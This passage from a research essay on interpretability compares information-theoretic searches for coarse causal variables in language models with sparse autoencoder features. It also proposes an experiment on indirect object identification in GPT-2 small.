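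The count is still useful as a warning that the number of influential features is not the number of independent causes. Several features can share one direction, and splitting that direction's effect among them can push each one below the threshold. Sarkar and Deka suspect that such splitting explains why the count fell from 328 to 171 when the dictionary grew to 65,536 features, but they had not saved the data needed to test this directly.

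### Many fine features and few coarse variables

Feature splitting makes it hard to say which features a macro-variable should match. Suppose a model records the month mentioned in a text, and later layers use it only to work out the season. A small dictionary might have one feature for each season, and a larger one might have one for each month. Both descriptions are causally valid, because setting either variable has a predictable effect. If another task requires the exact month, setting the season becomes ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which month. The right level of detail depends on how later layers use the month, and one macro-variable may correspond to a group of features.

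Features seem to form such groups. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found that they cluster in space far more than they would under a random geometry. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) introduced autoencoders in which general features have more specific ones beneath them. Neither approach identifies one level as the correct one.

The objectives also differ. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct one layer's activations, without regard to the layers that produce or use them. Effective information, Ψ and closure all depend on later states. A feature can be essential for reconstructing an activation but have no influence on later states, or the reverse.

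Information-based searches also differ from sparse autoencoders in how they treat rare features. A sparse autoencoder can give a feature its own latent even if the feature is active on only one token in a thousand. If that feature is either on or off, its entropy is 0.011 bits, so it can add at most that much to any mutual information calculated from ordinary recordings. A property that is present half the time can add up to one bit. Searches that maximise Ψ or use an information bottleneck will therefore tend to favour common, broad properties. Effective information avoids this by setting the variables to each state equally often, but this gives great weight to states that rarely occur.

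Redundancy makes the variables even less likely to match the features researchers study, because Ψ penalises information that many neurons share. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a trade-off in which redundant information survives damage to individual parts, while synergistic information is efficient but fragile. A network that has to store something reliably may therefore store it redundantly, which lowers its Ψ score.

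The two kinds of variable probably overlap in one place, the features that stay active across long stretches of text. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a language model's activations at one position in a text are to those at later positions. The similarity lasted longer in deeper layers, and so did the activity of individual sparse autoencoder features. Removing the persistent features reduced the similarity, as one would expect if they carry it. A search for variables that predict their own future should find some of these features, or groups of them. *Priors in Time* (2025) uses the same regularity more directly by splitting each activation into a part that is predictable over time and a remainder.

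But persistence alone isn't evidence of use. A record of the topic could last for a whole page without affecting the next word.

### Variables without names

Requiring a match with known features could also be the wrong standard. A network may use a distinction that people have no word for, and a variable that captures it would not match any human concept. On this view, a variable has meaning if we can say when it takes each value and what happens when it changes, even if the description is long and unfamiliar.

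A possible example in Levinson's results is a group of 26 latents that passed the predictive test on both sets of examples and had an advantage over the best single latent for all 50 tokens tested. A language model gave inconsistent labels for the group's three corners when asked repeatedly. The best guess was that the corners separate content words, function words and specialised vocabulary.

Levinson tested steering only for groups whose labels were reliable enough, because the score depended on whether the new text fitted the label. This excluded four of the five groups that had passed the predictive test. An experimenter could still test an unlabeled variable by swapping its value between two texts and checking whether the next-token probabilities move in the direction that the variable's coordinates predict.

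The objection is right that a causal test should not depend on naming the variable first. But a variable that nobody can describe is hard to check on new kinds of input, and some high-scoring variables, such as the parity of two unrelated bits, are easy to describe and still explain nothing. An unnamed variable deserves attention if it passes causal tests on new inputs and a short rule predicts its value. Without such a rule, the variable might be useful for controlling a model but would not yet explain it.

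### A design for the missing comparison

Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small would be a practical starting point. The circuit is well known, and Munigety's experiments took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor. The known variables are whether the giver was introduced first or second, and which name is the answer. The prompts also mention a place and an object, which don't affect the answer and so can serve as controls.

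The micro-state would be the residual stream after layer 8 at all 15 positions in the prompt, or 11,520 numbers. Its next state would be the same quantities after layer 9, the first layer with heads that copy the name. The micro-state should include every position because attention can bring in information from any of them. Each layer adds to the same vectors, so the same encoder can be applied before and after layer 9. For the same reason, much of the state passes through unchanged and almost any direction will partly predict its own value after the layer, so every score needs to be compared with scores for random directions.

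Separate linear encoders, with 1 to 32 dimensions, would then learn variables under four objectives:

- effective information per dimension, with a limit on reconstruction error after removal of the dominant direction;
- Ψ with a correction for redundancy, judged only against the controls because it will probably be negative;
- the smallest closure gap among variables that carry at least 1 bit, which rules out constants;
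- an information bottleneck with the model's output as its target.

None of the searches should use the results of swaps, so that the swaps remain an independent test. Each search should run ten times on the trained model, ten times on a copy with random weights, and ten times on data with the next states shuffled. The features for comparison would come from ten sparse autoencoders trained with the dominant direction removed.

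| Criterion | Measurement | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | How well the variable predicts the giver's position and the answer | How well it predicts the place and object |
| Reappearance | Overlap of the subspaces found in different runs | Overlap between autoencoder runs |
| Effect | Share of swaps that produce the predicted answer | Random directions and groups of features |
| Coverage | How much of the 3.73-logit preference survives when the rest of the layer comes from another prompt | The same number of principal components |

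The tests should use names and sentence patterns that did not appear in the search, and the swap test should count only swaps that should change the answer. With 3,000 swaps, Asiaee's simplest interval would have a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. The experimenter should also run an unmapped-variable test on the directions the explanation leaves out.

If the variables agree with the giver's position and pass the swap test in the trained model only, they would match in the strong sense. If they pass the swap test but agree with no known feature, they would be candidates for a new one, and the next step would be to look for a rule that predicts their values. If they score high but fail the swap test, that would show that the objective selects the wrong variables, at least on this task.

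Testing on a second task would reduce the risk that a good result comes from a lucky choice of circuit. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes subnetworks of interpretable features that affect a language model's behaviour. These include 56 features for subject-verb agreement, which Sarkar and Deka used as a reference. A ranking by estimated effect placed 55 of the 56 in the top 5% on suitable sentences, but recovered only 4% of them on general text. The information scores should therefore be calculated on sentences from the task, since a search on general text could miss the relevant variables even if the objective works.
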